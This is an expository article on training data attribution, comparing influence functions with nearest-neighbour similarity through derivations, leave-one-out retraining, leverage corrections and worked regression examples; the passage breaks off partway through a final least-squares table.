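# Influence functions and nearest neighbours as estimates of how a training example changes test loss

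## What does it mean for a training example to affect a prediction?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine learning model. People use it to explain individual predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data and decide which data to keep. One method, the influence function, estimates without retraining how the model's loss on a test example would change if one training example carried slightly more weight or were absent. Another common method, which takes less computation, is to find the training examples nearest to the test example.

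Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits labels a new image of a 7 as a 1. We could look for the training images that resemble the 7, or for those whose removal before training would have raised or lowered the classifier's error on it. These two groups may or may not overlap. Resemblance depends only on the two images being compared, but the effect of removing a training image also depends on the model, the training procedure and the other training images.

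The notation here is that of Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that revived influence functions for deep learning. A training example is a pair $z = (x, y)$, an input with its label, and the training set holds $n$ of them, $z_1$ to $z_n$. The test example $z_{\text{test}} = (x_{\text{test}}, y_{\text{test}})$ is a pair that plays no part in training. The parameters $\theta$ are the $p$ adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on $z$ with those parameters. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average training loss

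$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$ is a list of $p$ slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter changes. The Hessian $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss $R$, and it describes how sharply $R$ curves around $\hat\theta$.

### Leave-one-out retraining

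The direct way to find the effect of removing an example is to remove it and train again. Write $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters that minimise the loss over the remaining $n-1$ examples. The change in test loss is

$$\Delta(z) = L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

If $\Delta(z)$ is positive, the loss rises without $z$, and $z$ is helpful. If it is negative, $z$ is harmful.

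A straight-line fit is small enough to do this by hand. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, illustrate the power of a single outlier with data that follow the line $y = 2x$, plus one stray point at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. Put the ordinary points at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$ and fit a line to all five by least squares, with the squared error as the loss. The stray point drags the line from $y = 2x$ to $y = 3.52 + 0.24x$. At a test input of 1.6, where the true value is 3.2, the fitted line gives 3.90, a loss of 0.50. Refitting five times, with a different point missing each time, gives these results:

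| Training example | Distance from test input | Change in test loss on removal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | +7.43 |
| (2, 4) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 1.4 | −0.43 |
| (4, 8) | 2.4 | −0.33 |
| (5, 1.2) | 3.4 | −0.50 |

The nearest training example, (2, 4), has no effect because the fitted line already passes through it. The farthest one is the most harmful. Even (3, 6), whose label is correct, does harm, because it raises a line that the stray point has already made too high at 1.6.

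Measuring the effect of each of $n$ training points this way takes $n$ refits. The retrained models can be reused for any number of test examples, but this helps little when $n$ is large. Koh and Liang used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so leaving out each image in turn would have taken 55,000 training runs. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) describes leave-one-out retraining as the standard measure of an example's importance, but says it takes too much computation to be practical on modern datasets.

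For neural networks, the reference answer is also less definite than it looks from the formula. Two training runs on the same data can end with different parameters, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the random seed alone can significantly change an example's influence. The answer can also depend on whether retraining starts from fresh random parameters (a cold start) or from the finished model's parameters (a warm start). Rohit and Laird explain that the two give the same result when the loss is smooth and convex (roughly bowl-shaped), but that this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

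### The sign of influence

An influence function replaces the $n$ retrainings with a derivative. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$, and call the resulting parameters $\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}$. This is up-weighting. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the test loss changes with that extra weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \left.\frac{d L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{\epsilon,z})}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}.$$

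A formula made of two gradients and the inverse of the Hessian gives the influence from the trained model alone. Every example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})/n$. With 1,000 training examples and an influence of −50, the predicted test loss rises by 0.05 when $z$ is removed, so $z$ is helpful.

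Negative influence therefore marks a helpful example and positive influence a harmful one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) states the same rule. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use "positive influence" for an example that improves the prediction, and they call such examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. Describing examples as helpful or harmful, based on how removing them changes the test loss, avoids confusion between the two conventions.

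### The nearest-neighbour heuristic

Finding examples that resemble the test example takes no retraining and no derivatives. The nearest-neighbour heuristic ranks training examples by closeness and treats the closest as the most relevant. Its user has to choose a vector $\phi(x)$ to stand for each input, and then a measure of closeness between vectors. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set out the usual measures:

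- Euclidean: $-\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{\text{test}}) \rVert^2$, the squared distance with a minus sign, so that larger means closer.
- Dot product: $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x_{\text{test}})$, which grows with the lengths of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction.
- Cosine: the dot product divided by the two lengths, which leaves only the angle.

Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine similarity can rank the same training examples differently. For a test vector (1, 0), the training vector (1, 1) is closer in Euclidean distance than (3, 1), but (3, 1) has the larger dot product (3 against 1) and the larger cosine (0.95 against 0.71). If all the vectors have the same length, the three rankings are identical.

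The vector $\phi(x)$ can be the raw input, such as the pixel values of an image, or it can come from inside the model, in which case the heuristic is called representation similarity. Hanawa and colleagues use either the last hidden layer or all the hidden layers concatenated. Ranking by pixel values doesn't use the model, so two classifiers that make quite different errors get the same list of neighbours. Representation similarity does depend on the trained model, but the training example's label affects the comparison only through its effect on the representation during training.

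The heuristic is popular partly because it takes little compute, needing only one pass of each example through the model to get the vectors and then an ordinary search. It is also popular because anyone can follow the result. Hanawa and colleagues point out that an explanation such as "this is a cat because similar training images were cats" resembles the way people reason from past cases. They cite a 2003 report that such explanations gave users more confidence in a prediction than a list of contributing features did. But that confidence is not evidence that the similar examples affected the prediction. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that judging attributions by eye is often subjective and unreliable, and that the visual similarity of two images may not fully explain how one affects the model's behaviour on the other.

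Some people who use nearest neighbours for attribution now distinguish similarity from causal effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs with a search tool that finds training passages similar to a given output. A separate embedding model converts each of about 11 billion passages into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A small learned network maps Steerling's internal vector for the output into the same space, and the search returns the nearest passages by cosine similarity. The paper classes this as training data attribution, but states that the method does not estimate the causal effect of removing a training example, because the inverse Hessian is intractable at that scale. It calls the method a "scalable proxy for influence". In a test with 1,000 passages from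 the index as queries, the search returned the passage itself among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This test measures how well the compressed index reproduces an exact search, not whether the retrieved passages changed the output.

### Measuring agreement with retraining

Cosine similarity and change in loss are different quantities, so a cosine of 0.9 can't be checked directly against a retrained model. We can instead compare the ranking of training examples by cosine with their ranking by change in loss after retraining. Rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (the same order). When there are no ties, Spearman's rho is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (k(k^2-1))$, where $k$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings,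 subtracts the number in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

In the straight-line fit, the order of the five points by closeness to the test input is $x = 2, 1, 3, 4, 5$, and their order from most helpful to most harmful is $1, 2, 4, 3, 5$. The squared rank differences sum to 4, which gives a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6. This seems to be a good result for distance. But if the points are ordered by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, the order is $1, 5, 3, 4, 2$, and rho falls to −0.3 and tau to −0.2. Distance is fairly good here at ranking the helpful point ahead of the harmful ones, but bad at separating points that matter from points that don't. Five points are too few to prove anything about real data, but a published correlation is hard to interpret without knowing whether the effects were ranked with or without their signs.

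Comparison with leave-one-out retraining still needs many training runs, each for what may be a tiny change in loss. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, which removes many examples at once. One draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it, and trains a model on each. For every subset one records the actual output $f$ of the retrained model on the test example, which may be its loss, and predicts that output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists,

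$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models suffice in practice.

For a small case, score each of the five points by what its presence adds to the test loss, which is the last column of the table with the signs reversed. Three subsets of three points then give:

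| Points in the subset ($x$) | Sum of scores | Test loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | −6.9 | 0.16 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.9 | 6.32 |

The first subset ranks lowest by summed scores, but the second ranks lowest after retraining, and the linear datamodeling score is 0.5. This happens even though each individual score is exactly right for removing one point. The point at $x = 1$ helps only by offsetting the stray point's upward pull on the line. With both removed, the line fits the other three points perfectly. Adding scores assumes that no such interactions exist, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A method can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other even when its scores are calculated correctly.

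Recent papers still use the score. *Daunce* (2025) defines the output as an average over the randomness of training, so it doesn't depend on a single seed. *FrED* (2026) restates the definition of Park and colleagues, with the same sum and Spearman correlation.

### Origins in statistics

The practice of perturbing one observation to see how a result changes is older than machine learning. The jackknife recomputes a statistic with each observation left out in turn. Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 instead changes an observation's weight by a tiny amount. Frank Hampel's work of 1974 made the influence function a tool of robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Dennis Cook studied the effect of removing single observations from linear regressions in 1977, and he and Sanford Weisberg developed these diagnostics further in a 1980 paper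 and a 1982 book. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) traces today's leave-one-out approximations back to Hampel, to Cook and Weisberg, and to Daryl Pregibon, whose 1981 method covers logistic regression. The early datasets were small enough to compute the effects exactly. One example in Cook and Weisberg's 1980 paper had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang applied the influence function to machine learning in 2017 and compared it with both actual retraining and nearest neighbours. Their test cases included a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters.

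## How is the up-weighting formula derived?

Measuring the influence of a training example $z$ directly would still require training twice, with and without the extra weight. The formula avoids this by using the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero at its minimum. After a small change of weight, the gradient must be zero again at the new minimum, and this condition determines how far the parameters move. Koh and Liang credit the formula to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) and derive it in an appendix, in the following steps.

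### From extra weight to new parameters

Up-weighting $z$ changes the training objective to $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ and moves its minimum from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}$. At the new minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero:

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}).$$

The unknown parameters appear inside both gradients, so this equation rarely has a direct solution. For a small $\epsilon$, though, the new minimum lies close to the old one. Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} - \hat\theta$ for the move between them, and replace each gradient by its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change times $\Delta$:

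$$0 \approx \big[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big] + \big[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta.$$

This step assumes the loss is twice-differentiable, because the rate of change of a gradient is a matrix of second derivatives. This matrix is the Hessian $H$ for the average loss $R$ and $\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)$ for the single example.

The next step assumes that training has reached the minimum, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$ and the first term drops out. The product $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\Delta$ is also negligible for small $\epsilon$, since it multiplies two small quantities. What remains is

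$$H\Delta \approx -\epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Solving for $\Delta$ requires the inverse of $H$, and here the derivation uses strict convexity. If the training loss curves upwards in every direction around $\hat\theta$, the inverse exists. Multiplying by it, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ shrink to zero gives the exact derivative:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

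The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ points in the direction that raises the loss on $z$ fastest. The minus sign moves the parameters the other way, because giving $z$ more weight makes it more important to lower its loss. The inverse Hessian sets how far they move. With a single parameter, the size of the rate is the slope divided by the curvature, so a slope of 1 gives a rate of 0.1 where the curvature is 10, and a rate of 10 where the curvature is 0.1. With many parameters, the same slope produces a longer move in a flat direction than in a sharply curved one. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* describes the same pattern for actual removal, where the Hessian is that of the remaining examples and the largest changes come from gradients that line up with its flattest directions.

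Koh and Liang call this derivation "not fully rigorous" because it discards small terms without bounding them. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead use the implicit function theorem, which guarantees under these assumptions that the minimum moves smoothly as $\epsilon$ varies. Differentiating the zero-gradient equation with respect to $\epsilon$ then gives the same formula.

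### From new parameters to test loss

The test loss depends on $\epsilon$ only through the parameters. By the chain rule, its rate of change is therefore the test gradient times the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The symbol $\top$ transposes the test gradient into a row of $p$ numbers. The formula multiplies this row by the $p \times p$ inverse Hessian and then by the column of $p$ numbers for the training example, so it gives a single number, which is negative for a helpful example.

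The measured quantity can be any differentiable function of the parameters, not just a loss. For example, it can be the predicted probability of one class, with the gradient of that probability replacing the test gradient. If the training example is also used as the test example, the formula gives $-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which is never positive when $H$ is positive definite. In that case, the formula never predicts that removing an example will lower the loss on that same example.

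### Removal as a negative weight

Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which cancels its weight in the average loss:

$$R(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z_i \neq z} L(z_i,\theta).$$

The right-hand side sums $n-1$ losses but divides by $n$. This doesn't change the answer, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. Setting $\epsilon = +1/n$ instead adds a second copy of $z$.

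The approximation lies in how we get from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The influence function takes the slope at zero and extends it as a straight line:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

We can test the formula by fitting one parameter $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, minimising the average of $(y-\theta)^2$. The best value is the mean, 4. For the number 10, the gradient is $-2(10-4) = -12$ and the Hessian is 2, so the parameter moves at a rate of $12/2 = 6$ per unit of extra weight. Removing the 10 changes its weight by $-1/4$, so the mean should change by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5. The actual mean of the other three numbers is 2.

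In this case we can write down the exact path between the two means. With an extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10, the minimum is at $(4 + 10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. The slope of this path is 6 at $\epsilon = 0$ but grows to 10.7 at $\epsilon = -1/4$, so a straight line with the slope at zero underestimates how far the mean moves. The error comes from discarding the term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)$. Removing the 10 removes its gradient, but it also removes a quarter of the curvature, which makes the mean move further.

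### When an assumption fails

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a loss with a kink, using a linear support vector machine trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, consists of two straight pieces with zero second derivative, so the second derivative doesn't depend on how close an example is to the kink. The influence estimates for removing examples were far too large. Koh and Liang then kept the trained model but calculated influence with a smooth curve in place of the hinge. The predicted changes then had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining under the original loss.

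Strict convexity fails when a model has more parameters than training examples and no penalty on the parameters' size. The training loss is then flat in some directions, so $H$ has no inverse. A penalty proportional to the squared length of $\theta$ makes $H$ invertible by adding the same positive curvature in every direction. The derivation needs positive curvature at $\hat\theta$, which strict convexity does not guarantee. For example, $\theta^4$ is strictly convex but has zero curvature at its minimum.

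If training stops early, the old gradient $g = \nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is not zero. Koh and Liang show that a small extra weight then gives a step of about

$$-H^{-1}g - \epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The term $-H^{-1}g$ is the parameter change that further training would produce anyway. It is the same whichever example is up-weighted, so it doesn't affect comparisons between training examples. The result holds only close to a minimum, and neural networks often break several of the assumptions.

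### The exact error in least squares

Even when every assumption holds, a full removal is not an infinitesimal one. In least-squares regression we can calculate the resulting error exactly. Let the prediction be $x^\top\theta$ and the loss $(y - x^\top\theta)^2$. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and $e = y - x^\top\hat\theta$ for the residual, the amount by which the fitted model misses the label of $z$. The gradient at $z$ is $-2ex$ and the Hessian is $(2/n)X^\top X$. Substituting them into the removal formula gives the estimate

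$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx -e\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x.$$

The squared loss has no derivatives beyond the second, so the expansion of the gradient is exact. The only thing missing is the discarded term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)$. Putting it back replaces $X^\top X$ with $X^\top X - xx^\top$, the same matrix without the removed example. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for updating an inverse after such a change, then yields

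$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta = \frac{-e\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x}{1-h}, \qquad h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

$h$ is the example's leverage. It measures how unusual the input is compared with the other inputs, allowing for how widely they spread in each direction. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the labels. If the example's label rose by one unit, the fitted value at $x$ would rise by $h$. At $h = 1$ the model passes exactly through the example whatever its label, and without that example the data no longer determine all the parameters. The leverages of the $n$ training examples add up to the number of parameters, $p$, so the average is $p/n$.

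The true parameter change is therefore the influence estimate divided by $1-h$. In the example with the mean, each of the four numbers has a leverage of 1/4, so the correct change is $-1.5/0.75 = -2$. Hu and colleagues cite this identity from 1970s statistics to dispute the common claim in machine learning that influence functions are accurate for linear models. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) notes that the exact effect depends only on residuals and leverages, so one least-squares fit is enough to calculate it for every example.

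The influence estimate can have a larger error for a loss than for the parameters. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives how much an example's own loss increases when that example is removed. The influence estimate of this increase is $2e^2h$. Correcting the Hessian raises it to $2e^2h/(1-h)$, and the curvature of the squared loss adds $e^2h^2/(1-h)^2$. The table gives the factors by which the true changes exceed the influence estimates.

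| Leverage $h$ | True parameter change ÷ estimate | True change in own loss ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

At a leverage of $h = 0.01$ the error is too small to matter for most purposes, but at $h = 0.5$ the influence estimate predicts only half of the parameter change. The factor $1/(1-h)$ is the sum of the series $1 + h + h^2 + \dots$, and the influence estimate keeps only the first term. Hu and colleagues prove that each higher-order term in the expansion in $\epsilon$ adds the next term of this series.

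Duplicates make the error worse. Suppose the training set contains $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$. Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them changes a prediction $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times as much as removing one. For four copies with a leverage of 0.2 each, the ratio is 16, but influence estimates give 4 because they add up. The true ratio is larger because the other three copies keep the fit almost unchanged when only one is removed.

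### Logistic regression

Outside least squares the Hessian changes as the parameters move, and the identity is no longer exact. A close relative of it survives in the Newton step, which uses the influence formula with the Hessian of the remaining examples. For logistic regression this again amounts to dividing by $1-h$. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give the leverage in this case as

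$$h = \hat y(1-\hat y)\,\frac{x^\top H^{-1}x}{n},$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability. An example that the model classifies with near certainty has almost no leverage, however unusual its input.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting. Plain influence usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version stayed close to the refitted result. The two versions nearly agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters, as in a dataset of film reviews with 40,000 examples and 512 features, where the average leverage was at most about 0.013. Plain influence became less accurate as they reduced the number of reviews. On a set of dog and fish images with 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples, plain influence was accurate only with a strong penalty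 on the size of the parameters, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed.

Earlier error bounds required the loss to have a minimum curvature at every parameter setting, which is often false even for convex models. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, assume this only near the Newton step. They then analyse logistic regression with normally distributed features, where $p$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average error after removing one example scales as $p/n^2$ for the Newton step and $p^{3/2}/n^2$ for influence. The parameter change is of order $\sqrt{p}/n$, so the relative error of influence is of order $p/n$, the same as the average leverage.

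### Why the ranking can survive

Someone looking for the most helpful or harmful examples needs the right order more than the right magnitudes. If all the examples had the same leverage, every estimated parameter change would be too small by the same factor, and the order of their effects on a prediction would be right. Unequal leverages can make two examples swap places, but only if their estimated effects are close enough. If every leverage is below 0.05, the correction factors lie between 1 and 1.053, so the two estimates must be within about 5% of each other. The correction factors are always positive, so they never turn a predicted rise into a fall.

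The straight-line fit with one stray point is a harder case, because fitting two parameters to five points gives an average leverage of 0.4. The test input is 1.6, where the fitted line is 0.70 too high.

| Training example | Leverage | Change in prediction: estimated | Change in prediction: actual | Change in test loss: estimated | Change in test loss: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | +0.84 | +2.11 | +1.19 | +7.43 |
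| (2, 4) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| (4, 8) | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0.6 | −0.28 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

For (1, 2), the estimated change in test loss is less than a sixth of the true change. Correcting for leverage raises the estimate from 1.19 to 2.97, and the remaining error of 4.46 comes from treating the curved test loss as a straight line. Every estimate still has the right sign, and the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss is 0.9.

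The only mistake in the influence ranking is that it puts (3, 6), rather than the stray point, as the most harmful example. This happens because the stray point has a leverage of 0.6, so its actual effect on the prediction is 2.5 times the estimate, while the factor for (3, 6) is only 1.25. Hu and colleagues give a similar example where the training point with the highest influence score is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most. They also prove that if two examples differ in leverage, there are labels and a test input for which influence fails to identify the most influential example. Influence estimates can therefore correlate highly with the actual effects over the whole training set and still be wrong about outliers.

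People often use influence to find outliers. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test image to the training data of a classifier for cars and trucks, then estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. Plain influence tended to underestimate the change, and dividing by $1-h$ brought the estimates much closer to the results of retraining.

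## Why does influence rank examples differently from distance?

Even an exact influence score can rank training examples quite differently from their distance to the test example, because influence depends on labels, the model's errors and the rest of the training data, none of which affects the distance between two inputs. Logistic regression is a good example because its gradients and Hessian are short enough to write out.

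### The factors in logistic regression

Take two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(z,\theta) = -\,\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\; y\, x.$$

The gradient is therefore the input vector $x$ multiplied by two numbers. One is the label. The other, $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$, is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, which we can call the example's error. Putting both gradients into the influence formula, as Koh and Liang do, gives

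$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\underbrace{y_{\text{test}}\,y}_{\text{label agreement}} \cdot \underbrace{\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})}_{\text{test error}} \cdot \underbrace{\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)}_{\text{training error}} \cdot \underbrace{x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x}_{\text{inner product}}.$$

Label agreement is 1 if the training and test examples have the same label and −1 if they don't. When the inner product is positive, a training example with the same label as the test example has negative influence and is helpful, and one with the other label is harmful.

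For a given test example, the test error is the same for every training example, so it scales all the scores without changing their order. It matters when we compare scores across test examples. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, every score is a fiftieth of what it would be at 0.5, other things being equal.

The training error changes the ranking. A training example whose label gets a probability of 0.99 has an error of 0.01, and one whose label gets 0.1 has an error of 0.9. With the same input and label agreement, the second would have 90 times the influence of the first.

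The remaining factor compares the two inputs, and it is the only one with a counterpart in the nearest-neighbour heuristic. The plain dot product $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$ and Euclidean distance both omit the labels, the two errors and the inverse Hessian. When all the training inputs have equal norms, the two measures give the same ranking, because $\lVert x - x_{\text{test}} \rVert^2$ is then a constant minus $2\,x_{\text{test}}^\top x$.

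### Why the same outliers keep appearing

The training error doesn't depend on the test example, so a training example with a large error gets a high score for many different test examples. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a logistic regression on MNIST and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 distinct training images came up. On average the model gave these images' own labels a probability of 0.168, so it got most of them badly wrong. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes, there were 2,279 distinct images, with an average probability of 0.431.

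The most influential examples rarely resemble the test image. Barshan and colleagues compared the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 examples by influence with the same number of nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. The lists overlapped by 1.3% to 2.7% for the logistic regression and by even less for the network.

The repeated outliers could be an artefact of the formula, so Barshan and colleagues also retrained the logistic regression for 100 random test images, each time leaving out the training image that one of the methods ranked first. Removing the image that influence ranked first raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors are about 0.0025, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the outliers do seem to affect the predictions. They also affect the model more broadly, since removing one moved the parameters 13 times as far as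 removing a nearest neighbour did.

Barshan and colleagues consider this a poor way to explain a single prediction to a user, who would see the same odd image given as the reason for many unrelated results. They instead divide each training example's influence by the length of the parameter change it causes. Influence measures how far that change goes along the test gradient, so a very long change scores highly even when its direction agrees only slightly with the gradient's. After the division, only the agreement in direction counts, as in cosine similarity.

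In two-class logistic regression, dividing by length removes the training error, because the error only multiplies the gradient. The score then depends on whether the labels agree and on the angle between the inputs, adjusted by the Hessian. With ten classes, the error has ten components, and the division removes only their overall size. In the MNIST experiment, the new score chose 8,582 distinct images for the 10,000 test images and overlapped with nearest neighbours by 26% to 35%. Removing its first choice raised the test loss by 0.0084, which is within the margin of error of plain influence.

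A network trained to identify the language of a surname illustrates the trade-off. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the top-ranked training examples by influence were Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Nasikan and Jugai. The top-ranked examples by the rescaled score were Russian names ending in "kov". The second list looks more like an explanation, but the rescaled score no longer estimates how much the test loss would change if a name were absent from the training set.

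### The Hessian as resistance

In logistic regression the Hessian is a weighted average over the training inputs. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to label 1 for the input $x_i$, then

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

Koh and Liang interpret it as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of $z$. Giving $z$ more weight pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. If the other inputs vary a lot in that direction, moving the parameters soon raises the loss on those examples, and the new minimum stays close to the old one. If they hardly vary in that direction, little opposes the move, so $z$ has more influence. (Strictly, $H$ also includes $z$ itself, which is why the exact answer in least squares needs the leverage correction.)

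An example adds more resistance to changes in the parameters when the model is less confident about it. The weight $q_i(1-q_i)$ is the product of the two class probabilities, so it is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Examples near the boundary between the classes therefore add much more resistance than examples far from it.

The effect on the inner product is easiest to follow along the Hessian's own axes. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_p$, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature $\lambda_j$, its eigenvalue. In these directions the two inner products are

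$$x_{\text{test}}^\top x = \sum_j (x_{\text{test}}^\top u_j)(x^\top u_j), \qquad x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x = \sum_j \frac{(x_{\text{test}}^\top u_j)(x^\top u_j)}{\lambda_j}.$$

The sums have the same terms, but the inverse Hessian in the influence sum divides each term by the curvature in its direction. Agreement between the two inputs therefore affects influence much more in a flat direction than in a steep one.

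*Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on choosing data for controlling a language model through its internal activations, describes the inverse Hessian in much the same way. It says that the inverse curvature down-weights directions in which small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions on reference data, and argues that this favours examples specific to the concept of interest over examples that disturb the model generally.

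### A least-squares example

Distance and influence can rank examples differently with only six training examples. The model is $x^\top\theta$ with two parameters and no intercept, and the loss is half the squared error. Four examples have the input (1, 0), with targets 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Two have the input (0, 1), with targets 1 and 0. Each parameter affects predictions for only one of the two groups, so the best fit sets each parameter to its group's mean target, giving $\hat\theta = (1, 0.5)$.

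The test input is (1, 0.8) and its target is 2.4. The model predicts $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, which is too low by 1. The test input is 0.80 from (1, 0) and 1.02 from (0, 1), so Euclidean distance ranks the first four examples above the last two. All the training inputs have length 1, so dot product and cosine give the same ranking.

With this loss, the gradient at a training example is $-e\,x$, where $e$ is again the residual. The Hessian is the average of $xx^\top$, a matrix with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 1.5 and 3 on the diagonal. The predicted change in test loss on removal is therefore

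$$-\frac{\mathcal{I}}{n} = \frac{e_{\text{test}}\; e \; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x}{6}.$$

| Training input | Target | Residual | Dot product | Inner product through $H^{-1}$ | Predicted change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.125 | +0.181 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.125 | −0.153 |
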